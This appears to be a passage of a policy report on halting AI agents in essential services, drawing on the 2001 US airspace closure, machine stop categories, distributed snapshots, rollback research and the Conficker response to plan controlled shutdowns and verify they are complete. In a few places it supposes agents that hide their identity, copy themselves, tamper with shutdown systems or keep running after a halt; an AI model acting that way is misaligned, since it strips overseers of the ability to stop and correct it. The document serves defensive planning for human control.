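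2. Staff identify the supplier of each item and ask what that supplier needs in turn. They follow the chain for at least two or three steps, where past failures did most of their damage.
3. They mark every AI agent on the chain and record the model, the company behind the agent program, and the cloud provider.
4. For each link they estimate how much function the service would lose and how quickly, and note any stocks or substitutes. They also check whether other organisations are counting on the same substitute.
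5. A regulator combines the maps and sorts them by provider. An official who is considering a halt of one model can then see which services to warn, and which will run into trouble first.
6. Analysts put careful numbers on the links that could change a decision, and leave the others as rough descriptions.

Stergiopoulos and colleagues describe how quickly the harm grows by giving each link a maximum impact from 1 to 9 and a time to reach it, on a ten-step scale from 15 minutes to more than four weeks. Suppose losing an ordering agent would have a maximum impact of 8 on a hospital, reached after one week. Three hours into the halt, their formulas give an impact of 2.4 if the harm starts slowly, 3.4 if it grows steadily and 4.5 if most of it comes early. The exact scores mean little, but an official could compare them to decide which hospitals to call first.

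The same researchers see incomplete information as a more basic problem than computing power, because operators usually assess only their own organisation and may not know or care about risks elsewhere in the chain. Finding the most critical points exactly becomes impractical on large maps, but the researchers' software gives approximate answers and handled random maps of up to a thousand infrastructures.

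Stix and colleagues recommend assessing possible cascades between AI and other systems before putting AI into a high-stakes setting. This is the easiest time to do it, since the buyer can still refuse to sign the contract. But the assessment goes out of date when a supplier adds an agent to an ordinary product in a routine update, or changes the model behind an existing one, and the supplier may have no duty to tell the hospitals that use the product.

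ITU illustrates the result with a hypothetical heatwave. A health authority's system for finding free beds and directing ambulances moved to a cloud provider eighteen months earlier. Nobody consulted the authority about the move, and no standard risk register lists the dependency. When the grid fails for 14 minutes and a data center's backup power does not fully work, the system goes down and three hospitals have to coordinate by telephone.

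Klaver and Luiijf give several reasons why digital dependencies are hard to find, all of which apply to AI agents. Some dependencies sit inside the equipment of a traditional sector, such as the precise time signals that electricity networks need. Others come from manufacturers and software companies that sell to many sectors at once. The operator of a critical service may be abroad or outside any ministry's responsibility. A product that looks like a toy can also become essential before the government notices.

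Planners need to know which of a supplier's services would stop or slow down within a day if a particular model became unavailable, and what the supplier would do about it. Asking only whether suppliers use AI would produce long and unhelpful lists. Small suppliers may be unable to answer the more detailed question without asking their own software companies, which may regard the answer as a commercial secret. A regulator could get around this by collecting the answers in confidence and requiring suppliers to report any change of model or cloud provider.

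The finished map would be dangerous, because it would show an attacker which company to disable to stop the most hospitals. The regulator would have to restrict access to it and give each organisation only the part that concerns its own suppliers. The regulator would also need to keep a copy on a system that didn't depend on any of the providers in the map, so that officials could read it during a halt.

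## Stopping in a safe order: the closure of US airspace in 2001

A dependency map helps officials predict which services a halt will disrupt. They also have to decide what order to stop systems in, because some tasks are dangerous to abandon halfway. On September 11, 2001, US air traffic controllers emptied the country's airspace in under three hours. They couldn't shut down the air traffic system all at once, because every aircraft in flight still needed fuel, a runway and a controller.

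### From one region to the whole country

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control. In 2001 it had 22 regional control centers and a national Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, which managed the overall flow of traffic. Hijackers seized four airliners that morning and flew two of them into the World Trade Center, at 8:46 and 9:03 am. The sequence below combines a timeline from the FAA with the 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, in which the official inquiry's staff reconstructed the morning from recordings and radar data (all times are US Eastern):

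- At 9:04 the Boston center stopped all departures from airports in its region.
- At 9:05 the New York center closed its airspace to departures, arrivals and through traffic.
- At 9:06 the FAA banned takeoffs in New York's region and three neighboring ones for any flight heading to or through New York's airspace. Two minutes later it extended this ban to the whole country.
- At 9:25 the Command Center banned all civilian takeoffs nationwide, whatever their destination.
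- At 9:42 the Command Center learned from television that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Its national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.
- At 10:39 the FAA issued a formal notice halting takeoffs and landings at all airports.
- At 12:15 pm the last commercial and private flights had left the sky over the 48 contiguous states.

About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident. Sources differ slightly on the times. The FAA puts the landing order at 9:45 am, and a chronology by the trade publication AIN (2007) lists the last civilian flight as landing at 2:07 pm, though it may count flights outside the 48 states.

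A ban on takeoffs, known as a ground stop, holds aircraft that are ready to leave and recalls those already taxiing. It was the easiest step to take and to reverse, since an aircraft at the gate can wait. It also limited the number of aircraft in the air, which were harder to deal with because they had to be landed. FlightGlobal puts normal US traffic at about 40,000 scheduled departures a day, or 28 a minute on average. At that rate, without the national ban, about 470 more aircraft would have taken off in the 17 minutes between the ban and the landing order.

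### Who gave the orders

The people running the air traffic system gave the decisive orders. A Command Center manager asked FAA headquarters whether it wanted a national ground stop, and the Command Center ordered one while executives were still discussing it. Early government statements credited the transportation secretary, Norman Mineta, with grounding all traffic at 9:25. AIN later corrected this, noting that the New York center had begun grounding traffic at 9:06.

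A request for military help had to go to more senior officials, and it stalled. At about 9:36 the Cleveland center asked whether anyone had called for fighters to intercept United 93, the fourth hijacked aircraft. The Command Center replied that people well above it had to decide. Thirteen minutes later the Command Center prompted headquarters again and was told that "everybody just left the room." According to the 9/11 Commission, nobody at headquarters asked the military for help with that flight. It crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, as its passengers fought the hijackers.

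A plan for halting AI agents should therefore name a duty manager who can stop new tasks without asking anyone. This step is easy to reverse, so stopping by mistake does little harm. California's oil refineries have a similar rule, which Perez traces to a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012. Any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

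### Whether anyone had rehearsed it

Commission staff called the landing order "totally unprecedented" and found the existing hijacking procedures unsuited to the attacks in every respect. A Cold War plan for clearing the skies, known as SCATANA, dated from 1971. It would have grounded non-military aircraft in a defense emergency while keeping the airspace open for a list of priority flights, starting with the president's. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001) reports that officials used SCATANA measures without invoking the plan by name, and that there had been no publicly acknowledged field test of such plans since 1962. AIN's later correction describes the Command Center's actions as ad hoc.

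The military procedure did come into use that day. Cader's *Four Days in September*, a booklet about the Canadian transport department's response, describes how an official named Doug Mein heard a radio call for "Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic" while flying over Saskatchewan. The call meant that NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command, had taken control of the airspace. Mein had practiced issuing this call in case of war but had never expected to hear it.

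The improvised closure probably worked because its parts were routine. Controllers land aircraft all day, and pilots regularly divert to other airports in bad weather. Utilities that rely on AI agents may have no routine for handing forty half-finished jobs to a dispatcher.

### Flights over the ocean

Closing US airspace left Canada to deal with about 500 flights that were already crossing the Atlantic or Pacific. They were entering Canadian airspace at a rate of one or two a minute, according to a chronology by Transport Canada, the country's transport department. The department had NAV CANADA, the company that runs Canadian air traffic control, sort the flights by fuel. John Read, who directed the department's response, recalled that contacting and sorting them took five minutes. The 270 flights with enough fuel to go back did so, and the rest landed at 17 Canadian airports. Wings Magazine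 adds that controllers kept flights from across the Atlantic away from Toronto and Montreal where possible.

Transport Canada counted 224 diverted passenger flights, carrying more than 33,000 people, and ten cargo flights. NAV CANADA put the total at 239 aircraft, according to the aviation site Aero Corner.

The fuel rule would adapt well to agents. An agent can cancel a task that it has barely begun and that is easy to undo. Otherwise, the agent or a person has to bring the task to the nearest acceptable stopping point.

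Landing made the aircraft safe but stranded their passengers. Some spent 16 hours or more on board while officials screened them. The airport at Stephenville, Newfoundland, normally screened about 37 passengers a day and received more than 1,700. Gander, a town of about 10,000, took in 6,656 people. If AI agents were halted, dispatchers and clerks would be in a similar position to those small airports, and anyone planning to hand them all the unfinished work would need to check how much they can accept.

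Canada managed partly because it had a general-purpose emergency center, with staff and telephone links to other agencies. The government had built it for an earthquake on the west coast and had since used it for an ice storm and an air crash. Communications were less reliable. The transport minister was driving back to Ottawa, and most of the phone batteries in his vehicle ran out on the way. National television also broadcast the center's phone number for airlines, and staff received an estimated 5,000 calls a day at the peak.

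### Flights that kept flying

Both countries still allowed some flights. The US Command Center released medical, military and police flights and gave each one its own code to transmit to radar. It linked each code to details that included the flight's route, its purpose and the names of everyone on board. Canada approved humanitarian flights one at a time, including one that took children to the United States for cancer treatment.

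The separate codes let controllers tell an approved flight from one that was ignoring the order. Exempt agents would need something similar, such as credentials they share with no other agent. Staff could then cancel every other agent's access without cutting off one that was defending a hospital's network.

### Reopening in stages

The closure lasted about two days for most airlines, but commercial aviation took seven months to recover fully. The first flights to resume, on September 12, were those the closure had interrupted. FAA's *Airports to Remain Closed, Mineta Says* (2001) announced that diverted flights could continue to their original destinations, carrying only their original passengers and after strict screening. Airlines could also move empty aircraft to where they needed them. All other takeoffs remained banned.

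Mineta reopened the airspace to commercial flights at 11 am on September 13, about 49 hours after the landing order. Airports reopened case by case. Each had to evacuate and search its terminals, end curbside check-in and let only ticketed passengers past the screening point. Mineta warned that such a complex system "cannot be brought back up instantly." Within hours, flights to New York's airports stopped again because of unspecified activity by federal agents, according to McAlary's Voice of America report, *U-S Aviation Reopened* (2001). Foreign airlines had to wait until they could show they met the new security rules.

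Private aircraft returned more slowly, starting with those easiest to supervise. On September 14 the government readmitted pilots who filed a flight plan and flew under a controller's direction, except near New York and Washington. Most pilots who navigated by sight had to wait, although Mineta let the FAA make exceptions for aircraft in the path of a tropical storm. A parked aircraft is usually safe until a storm approaches, and a stopped agent's work can likewise become unsafe if conditions change.

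In October the FAA restored this kind of flying around 15 large metropolitan areas and then 12 more, but not around Boston, New York or Washington. Reagan National Airport, which is close to the Pentagon, reopened on October 4 with flights to eight cities. According to an FAA chronology, three small airports in Maryland stayed largely shut until February 2002. The government allowed Reagan National to return to full capacity by April 15, which completed the recovery of commercial aviation.

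Canada restarted flights in a similar order. On September 12 it allowed diverted domestic flights first, then diverted foreign flights bound for countries other than the United States, then most ordinary domestic flights, and that evening the diverted flights bound for the United States. It allowed cargo last, on September 14, and the final diverted aircraft left on September 17.

Most of the work was deciding what "safe to fly" now meant. Transport Canada usually took two years to process one set of security regulations, but in the two weeks after the attacks it processed ten, at about six hours each. According to an FAA account, many of the agency's staff worked 14 to 16 hours a day for 45 days on tasks that included new security rules and reopening plans. Neither country had a ready-made test for reopening, and European regulators had the same problem when volcanic ash closed their airspace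 in 2010.

Officials can more easily tell when to resume flights after a technical fault. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that a network fault at the FAA had caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. After a fault like that, flights can resume once engineers have repaired the network and checked that it is stable. In 2001 the air traffic control system was working, and officials had to judge whether an outside threat had passed. A halt of AI agents over a faulty update would resemble the 2026 grounding, while one over a suspected loss of control would be closer to 2001.

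### Immediate and controlled stops

Engineers distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing the machine to rest first. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, each of which has a rough equivalent for an AI agent.

| Stop category | What happens to the machine | Equivalent for an agent | When it fits |
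|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Cancel its access and shut down its servers immediately | The agent is doing more harm than its abandoned tasks would |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then power goes off | Wind down its tasks, then cancel access and shut down | The agent is faulty but still respects its limits |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and power stays on | Wind down its tasks and leave the agent program idle | The halt will be short and nobody suspects the agent program |

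Escalators are an example of why the difference matters. The emergency button stops an escalator at once and can throw riders off their feet, so using it makes sense only when somebody is already in danger. Perez describes the "glide stop" on the Washington Metro, which brought an escalator to rest gently within 60 inches (about 1.5 meters).

Stopping a chemical plant immediately can cause the accident the stop was meant to prevent. Suppose a reactor mixes two chemicals that give off heat as they combine. Operators first stop adding chemicals. They keep the stirrer and the cooling water running until the material inside has finished reacting, then turn off the pumps. If someone cut the power to the whole plant, the cooling would fail while the reaction continued, and the reactor could overheat and burst.

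Plants have safeguards in case operators get this wrong. Perez describes several layers of protection, including an automatic system that closes valves when a measurement such as pressure crosses a limit, and relief valves in case that system fails. In a common design, the process also moves toward its safe state when it loses power or signal. An agent program could copy this by sending its list of open tasks to a dispatcher's screen whenever it loses contact with the model.

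Attackers can also target the shutdown system. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. The software that halts an agent should therefore run on a system that the agent has no permission to change.

### A halt sequence for the utility's agent

The airspace closure and the reactor follow the same order: stop new work, bring existing work to a safe state, then switch off. Suppose the utility discovers that its crew-scheduling agent is misreading priority codes. The agent has 40 open tasks and is otherwise behaving normally. A controlled stop could go like this:

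1. Refuse new tasks. Staff set the agent program to reject new outage alerts and send them to dispatchers. They also switch off its timers, because otherwise the hourly progress checks would start new work.
2. Finish or hand over the open tasks within ten minutes. Twenty-five repairs have no crew yet, so they go straight to the dispatchers. Ten tasks need one more routine step, such as a text message to customers, and the agent completes these with a person approving each action. The last five involve crews on the road or at work, including crew 7. A dispatcher radios each crew and takes charge of its job. When the ten minutes are up, people take over whatever is left.
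3. Revoke access. Staff cancel the agent program's credentials. If they had done this first, the program could not have sent the last messages or transferred its bookings.
4. Stop the servers. Staff copy the logs and the task list, and then shut down the agent program.

The order has to change if the agent is dangerous. If it were sending crews to live power lines, letting it run for ten more minutes could kill someone, so staff should revoke its access at once. Dispatchers would then have to reconstruct the 40 tasks by checking the work-order system and calling crews, which is slower and more likely to miss something. The choice depends on whether the agent or its abandoned work would do more harm in those ten minutes. If staff can't tell, they can block the riskiest actions immediately and wind down the rest.

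A model provider could apply the same sequence to thousands of customers. In a technique cloud engineers call draining, a server accepts no new work but finishes what it has. Anthropic could refuse to start new conversations with Claude and keep answering existing ones for ten minutes. This would let many agents reach a stopping point, whereas in June 2026 Simon Willison's access to Fable 5 ended between one call and the next. But the provider can't tell which conversations matter most, so a utility would still need to hand over its own urgent tasks. Draining would also be a poor choice against an attacker, who could use the ten minutes.

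### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

The FAA knew it had roughly 4,500 aircraft to land. They had filed flight plans, and their controllers all worked for one agency. There is no similar count of AI agents, and no single organisation controls them, so an order like Sliney's would have to pass through thousands of separate organisations.

Even good tracking left gaps. The hijackers switched off the transponders on three of the four aircraft, which removed the signal that identified each one to controllers. Radar could still detect an unidentified object, but controllers at the regional centers did not usually display those signals. The FAA also passed a mistake to the military. At 9:21 it reported that American 11, which had hit the North Tower 35 minutes earlier, was still flying toward Washington, and the military launched fighters in response. An AI agent that hides its identity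 would be harder to find than an aircraft with its transponder off, because no equivalent of radar covers the whole internet. Investigators would have to search each company's logs separately.

The landing order also depended on pilots who wanted to obey it and could judge for themselves how to land safely. It had no effect on the hijackers of United 93. An AI agent may lack a pilot's ability to judge what is safe to leave unfinished, and it may be the system that people no longer trust. A halt should therefore rely on an agent to wind down its own tasks only while people can check what it does.

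Another difference is that AI agents act faster than aircraft. The FAA took 21 minutes to widen its takeoff ban from one region to the whole country, during which an aircraft could travel perhaps 200 miles. An agent could complete hundreds of small actions in that time, so the ban on new tasks has to take effect automatically once someone orders it.

Aircraft also run out of fuel, so every flight on September 11 had to come down within hours, whether or not its pilot had heard the order. An AI agent can keep working for as long as someone pays for its servers, and it may be able to copy itself. An agent that the halt misses may go unnoticed for weeks.

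## Unfinished actions, and proof that the halt is complete

Shutting down an agent's servers does not complete a halt. Actions the agent started may continue without it or be left unfinished, and an unlisted agent may still be running.

### What a stopped agent leaves behind

Suppose the utility's crew-scheduling agent can also buy parts, and staff shut it down at 2:14 am. A minute earlier it had sent a supplier a $40,000 payment for a transformer. The bank has not settled the payment, so nobody can know whether it will go through. The agent was also moving a repair from crew 7 to crew 9. It had deleted the job from crew 7's list but not yet added it to crew 9's, so neither crew has it. At 3 am a timer on a separate server will text 600 customers that their power is back, whether or not it is. The agent had also asked a hospital whether its generator was working, and the reply will go to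 a mailbox that nobody reads.

A dispatcher who knows about these problems can correct the job lists, cancel the text messages and watch the mailbox. The payment is harder to handle, because the utility may buy two transformers if the dispatcher pays again and may get none if nobody pays.

### Recording many systems at once

The dispatcher first needs an accurate list of where everything stood. Copying each system's records in turn can make it wrong, because work moves between systems during the copying. Suppose one agent schedules crews in the north, another schedules crews in the south, and the northern agent transfers crew 7 to the southern one by message. Crew 7 appears on both lists if staff copy the northern list before the transfer and the southern list after it, and may appear on neither if they copy the southern list first. Without a shared clock, staff can't copy both lists at the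 same instant, and even simultaneous copies would miss a message in transit.

The standard solution, from 1985, is the algorithm of Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*. It uses a marker, a special message that tells the receiving program to record its state. With crew 7's transfer already on its way south, it works like this:

1. The southern agent program records its own list, which does not include crew 7, and sends a marker north. From now on it also records every message that arrives from the north.
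2. The marker reaches the northern program, which records its own list, also without crew 7. It notes that no other messages were on their way from the south, and sends a marker back before sending anything else.
3. The transfer arrives in the south. The southern program has already recorded its list, so it saves the transfer separately, as a message in transit.
4. The northern marker arrives, and the southern program stops recording messages.

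In the snapshot, crew 7 is on neither list but is in the one transfer in transit, so it appears exactly once. This works because messages arrive in the order they were sent, so the messages that arrive before the northern marker are exactly those the northern program sent before it recorded its list.

The agents keep working during the recording. The combined record may describe a state the system was never in, but Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could have passed through that state between the start and the end of the recording.

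A snapshot can also test whether all work has ended, meaning that every agent is idle and no message is in transit. If the test succeeds, work had ended by the time the recording finished. If it fails, staff know only that work had not ended when the recording began, so they need to take another. An active timer must count as unfinished work because it could restart other work.

The method works only if every participant follows the marker rules and every message arrives in order. A bank or a customer's phone won't follow those rules or guarantee that order, so the utility could take a snapshot of its own agents and then check outside payments and messages one by one.

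### Undoing half-finished work

Once staff know what is unfinished, they can complete or undo it. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes a way to undo long database jobs by splitting them into short transactions and pairing these with compensating transactions, which make up for steps already taken. The database then either completes the whole sequence or runs the compensating transactions.

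For a pole replacement, the agent might reserve a pole, book a crew, pay a contractor and text the customers. If a halt interrupts the job after the payment, the utility requests a refund, cancels the crew and releases the pole, usually in that order. These steps require working credentials, so staff should give a dispatcher access before they revoke the agent's.

Compensation cannot always undo a step's consequences, because other people can see and respond to the step as soon as it takes effect. Another crew may have found no poles in stock and driven to a different depot, and releasing the reserved pole won't undo that trip. The contractor may refuse the refund. A customer who relied on a wrong text message may touch a live wire before the correction arrives.

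### Experiments on rollback for AI agents

Researchers have adapted this method for AI agents. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM (2025), which prepares compensating actions when it plans a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. It also describes STRATUS, in which a separate "Undo Agent" reverses recorded actions. *POLAR* objects that people can check such a rollback only afterwards, and proposes showing them the recovery steps before they approve the original action. This would be valuable in a halt because dispatchers would have the instructions for undoing a task before the agent stopped.

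The best measurements of rewinding come from *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The system saves an agent's files and its context, the text it is working from, at each step, so a stuck agent can return to an earlier step with a note about what went wrong. On 82 software engineering tasks, this raised the success rate of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 62% to 88%. The researchers also continued each of 50 failed runs in two ways. Rewinding rescued 30% of them, and carrying on from the point of failure rescued 8%.

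With partial rollback, which restored the context but not the files, agents succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 62% with no rollback. An agent that returns to an old state in a changed world may do worse than one that continues. The utility would face the same problem if it restored its agent to last night's state after dispatchers had spent the day moving crews.

*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) tested recovery after an agent's tools failed. When the failure came late in a task, repeating only the interrupted turn completed 27 to 29 of 30 goals, depending on the version. It also used about 20% less energy per completed goal than starting the task again.

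Neither result covers effects outside the agent's own environment. Zhuang and colleagues' system restores files but does not undo network requests or calls to other companies' services. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that restoring an agent can cause new harm, because the agent may repeat outside actions unless the system recorded which ones had already taken effect. For example, a utility that restored its agent to its 2:12 am state could pay for the transformer twice.

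*Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found rollback in only 27 of 435 works and no measurement of how well recovery worked. Zhuang and colleagues have since begun to measure this, but only for single agents recovering from their own mistakes. Their results provide little evidence of how well recovery would work when an outsider stops hundreds of agents in the middle of transactions with other firms.

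### Making irreversible actions wait

An agent program can hold an irreversible action for a set interval before it takes effect, and anyone with authority can cancel the action during that time. This is called delayed finality. An agent that places 12 orders an hour, each with a 30-minute wait, has about six waiting at any time. A halt could cancel all six with no drawback beyond the delay.

The program also needs a rule for orders whose waiting period ends during a halt. If these orders go ahead by default, they will do so after everyone believes the agent has stopped. *Right to History* (2026) describes a safer design, in which an action waits for human approval and can lapse if none comes in time. After approval, the software checks the agent's permissions again, so it would reject an order if staff had revoked those permissions in the meantime.

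Waiting a fixed time works poorly for payments, which can take seconds or days to settle. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead proposes that the software wait for a particular condition and reassess if it isn't met by a deadline. Sharma (2026) tested a similar rule in *FinalityBench*, using a simulated shop where late and missing messages left four systems with conflicting information about whether a customer had paid.

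In one case, a payment settles 290 seconds after the shop submits it, but the payment processor's local record is never updated. An agent that checks this record concludes that the money hasn't arrived. If it submits the charge under a new reference number, the customer pays twice. Reusing the original number is safe because the processor recognises the repeat. The record that staff hand to dispatchers in a halt should therefore include the reference number of every unsettled payment.

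Sharma compared nine simple decision rules on 321 tasks. The rule of shipping goods at the first sign of payment was right 66% of the time, while the rule of waiting for confirmation from the authoritative record was right 85% of the time. The weakness of shipping early became clearer when Sharma isolated pairs of tasks that were identical at the time of the decision, but in which one payment later settled and the other failed. Compared with a reference rule that was given each payment's outcome in advance, shipping early lost an average of $254 per task on those pairs, and waiting lost $104.

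Waiting can also do harm. The cautious rule lost $245 per task when confirmation came after the delivery deadline. A half-hour wait is sensible for the utility's transformer order but dangerous for its warning about a fallen line.

### What to preserve

Investigators and the staff who restart the agents need many of the same records, for different reasons.

| Record | Use in an investigation | Use in a restart | What an abrupt power cut can destroy |
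|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, version and settings | Reproducing the fault | Confirming which version is returning | A modified copy that exists only in working memory |
| Logs | Establishing who did what, and when | Avoiding repeated actions | The last entries, if the program had not yet saved them |
| Agent's memory | Finding what the agent had read, including hidden instructions | Resuming long tasks | The current conversation; notes that the program was still saving |
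| Pending tasks, timers and payment references | Seeing what the agent was about to do | Giving dispatchers and the restarted agent a worklist | Any queue that exists only in working memory |

A computer's working memory loses its contents without power, and many programs save to disk in batches. The records investigators most want to see, those from the final seconds before a stop, are therefore the easiest to lose. Some rented cloud servers also delete their temporary disks when they shut down.

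If an agent is dangerous, staff can usually disconnect its machine from the network first and leave the power on while they copy the memory. Disconnecting it stops most outside effects at once. They should keep one sealed copy for investigators and a separate one for the restart. The restart copy needs cleaning, since the agent's memory may still contain the malicious instruction that caused the halt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, that likewise decides what information should survive a rollback separately from where to resume.

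The AI Kill Switch Act requires the model company to preserve material. Deployers hold much of the other relevant material, such as the utility's task list and the agent's notes, so a preservation order has to cover them too.

### Checking that every agent has stopped

An operator's statement that it has stopped its agents covers only the agents it knows about. The utility could check its own halt as follows:

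1. Staff mark each agent in the inventory as stopped, with the time.
2. They search the credential logs for any successful use after that time. A match means that an agent is still running or that another program shares its account.
3. They search network traffic for connections to AI companies from machines that are not in the inventory.
4. They look for copies on test systems, backup sites and rented servers. A model on the utility's own machines may make no outside connections, so they also look for processors that are unexpectedly busy.
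5. They keep watching until the longest timer has run. A monthly billing agent can look stopped for four weeks.
6. Someone outside the utility repeats the main checks, using records that the utility doesn't control, such as the model provider's list of calls and the bank's list of payment requests.

Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many agents both missed. Suppose the traffic search finds 40 agents and the credential search finds 30, with 24 in common. The credential search found 24 of the 40 agents in the traffic search, or 60%. If its 30 agents are also 60% of the total, there are about 50 agents. The two searches together found 46, so about four are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because an agent that is hard to find with one search may well be hard to find with the other.

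A lack of activity is also weaker evidence of a complete halt than it seems. If a hidden agent acts at random times, once a day on average, it has a 37% chance of doing nothing on the first day. Staff would have to watch for three days to reduce the chance of seeing no activity to 5%.

The outside check matters most when the operator is mistaken about its own systems. In the four days before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, a regulator that asked only OpenAI might have received an honest but wrong answer.

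### How rival firms contained Conficker

A national halt would need many companies to act together and check one another's work. Security companies did this in 2009 against Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of Windows computers. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how they organised themselves without any power to compel one another.

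Each day, infected computers generated a list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author had to register only one address to send them instructions. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, and the registries that manage web addresses blocked or registered those on it first. Microsoft, antivirus firms and universities also took part. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, waived its fees, and China's registry agreed to block its share.

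The group directed many of the addresses to its own servers, which logged the infected computers that contacted them. Competing companies pooled these logs at Georgia Tech, a university they accepted as neutral. After a halt, a model provider could make a similar count by logging the agent programs that still try to reach the withdrawn model.

Members double-checked each day's list of 250 addresses, but in March 2009 human error left two unregistered, and more computers downloaded a new version of the worm. Members had registered more than 99.9% of that month's addresses. In all, nearly a million computers upgraded to the new version.

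From April 1 the new version of Conficker chose from 50,000 addresses a day, spread across more than 100 registries, most of them national. The group had less than three weeks to reach all the registries. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), ICANN's own account, says some refused to block anything without a court order. Most cooperated, and on April 1 the group blocked every address. But the new version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, and a week later its author used this route to install fake antivirus software.

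The group largely achieved its main aim of keeping the author from controlling the infected computers, but it did not clean them. About seven million were still infected in October 2009, so the blocking had to continue every day, and some national registries were already planning to stop. Cancelling an agent's credentials has the same weakness, since the agent may keep running and regain access if anyone relaxes the controls.

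The Conficker Working Group is encouraging evidence that competitors can coordinate quickly, but its members had little to lose by blocking a worm. Companies asked to halt their own agents would lose revenue and might need a legal order. Piscitello also found that nobody in the group had formally tracked who did what, which made the response hard to reconstruct a year later.

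## Running essential services without AI

People still need the work an agent was doing after it is halted. When a utility halts its crew-scheduling agent, for example, customers keep reporting outages, and someone has to respond to them. The utility has to keep this fallback operation running until the agent returns.

### Four ways to carry on

The utility could hand the work to dispatchers, go back to older software, connect its agent program to another company's model, or do less. Most services would need a mixture of these.

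| Option | What it needs | How it can fail | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| People take over | Trained staff with logins and current records | Too few of them, or too long out of practice | Small caseloads, in any kind of halt |
| Older software takes over | A maintained copy, and data it can still read | Nobody has updated it or remembers how to use it | Routine work with fixed rules |
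| Another provider's model takes over | Testing in advance, and reserved capacity | It shares the flaw, or everyone switches to it at once | A halt of one model or provider |
| The service shrinks | A priority list agreed beforehand | Postponed work becomes urgent | Long or national halts |

Switching to another model would disrupt the work least, but in a wide halt the substitute may not have enough capacity. Suppose three providers each have 100 servers and use 80 of them, and officials halt one provider. The other two have 40 spare servers between them, enough for only half the displaced work. A hospital could pay to reserve capacity in advance, but those servers would usually sit idle.

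Spare capacity on another model doesn't help if that model has the same flaw. A hidden instruction that hijacks agents built on Claude may also work on a rival model, so the utility should try the known attack on the substitute in a test system before connecting it. If the fault is in the agent program, switching models won't fix it. If the halt covers all agents, the utility can't use a substitute agent.

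Older software may still be usable during a halt. The utility's schedule optimizer, its fastest tool, can keep running when Claude stops. For dispatchers to use it themselves, someone has to build a screen before the halt where they can enter outages and read the schedules.

*AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends ranking the processes that depend on agents by how much harm losing them would cause, and writing manual instructions for the most important ones first. The instructions should include the access credentials staff will need and a clear trigger, such as an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, so that staff don't waste time debating whether to begin. More than one or two people must be able to follow them. The most common and most dangerous mistake is to store the instructions on a system that fails along with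 the agents.

### Why people struggle to take work back

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on chemical plants and aircraft cockpits, makes the classic argument about handing work back to people. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and step in when it fails, but people's skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice overshoots back and forth. After years of watching a screen, the expert may perform like a novice, yet has to take over just when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

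Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over without warning has to act on very little information.

The first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand, but their successors may never have done so. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or else having them practice on a simulator. Bainbridge made similar points about scheduling and fault diagnosis, which are closer to what AI agents do. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

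### How much skill people lose

Bainbridge's paper does not measure how quickly professionals lose skill. The most discussed attempt to do so is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). Four Polish centers introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

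The drop in detection may have causes other than lost skill. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that clinicians with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, although the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. It also notes that detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

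A Norwegian trial imitated a halt more closely because it took the AI software away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the software and 27.2% after they lost it. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest decline. The software had not improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have come to rely on it.

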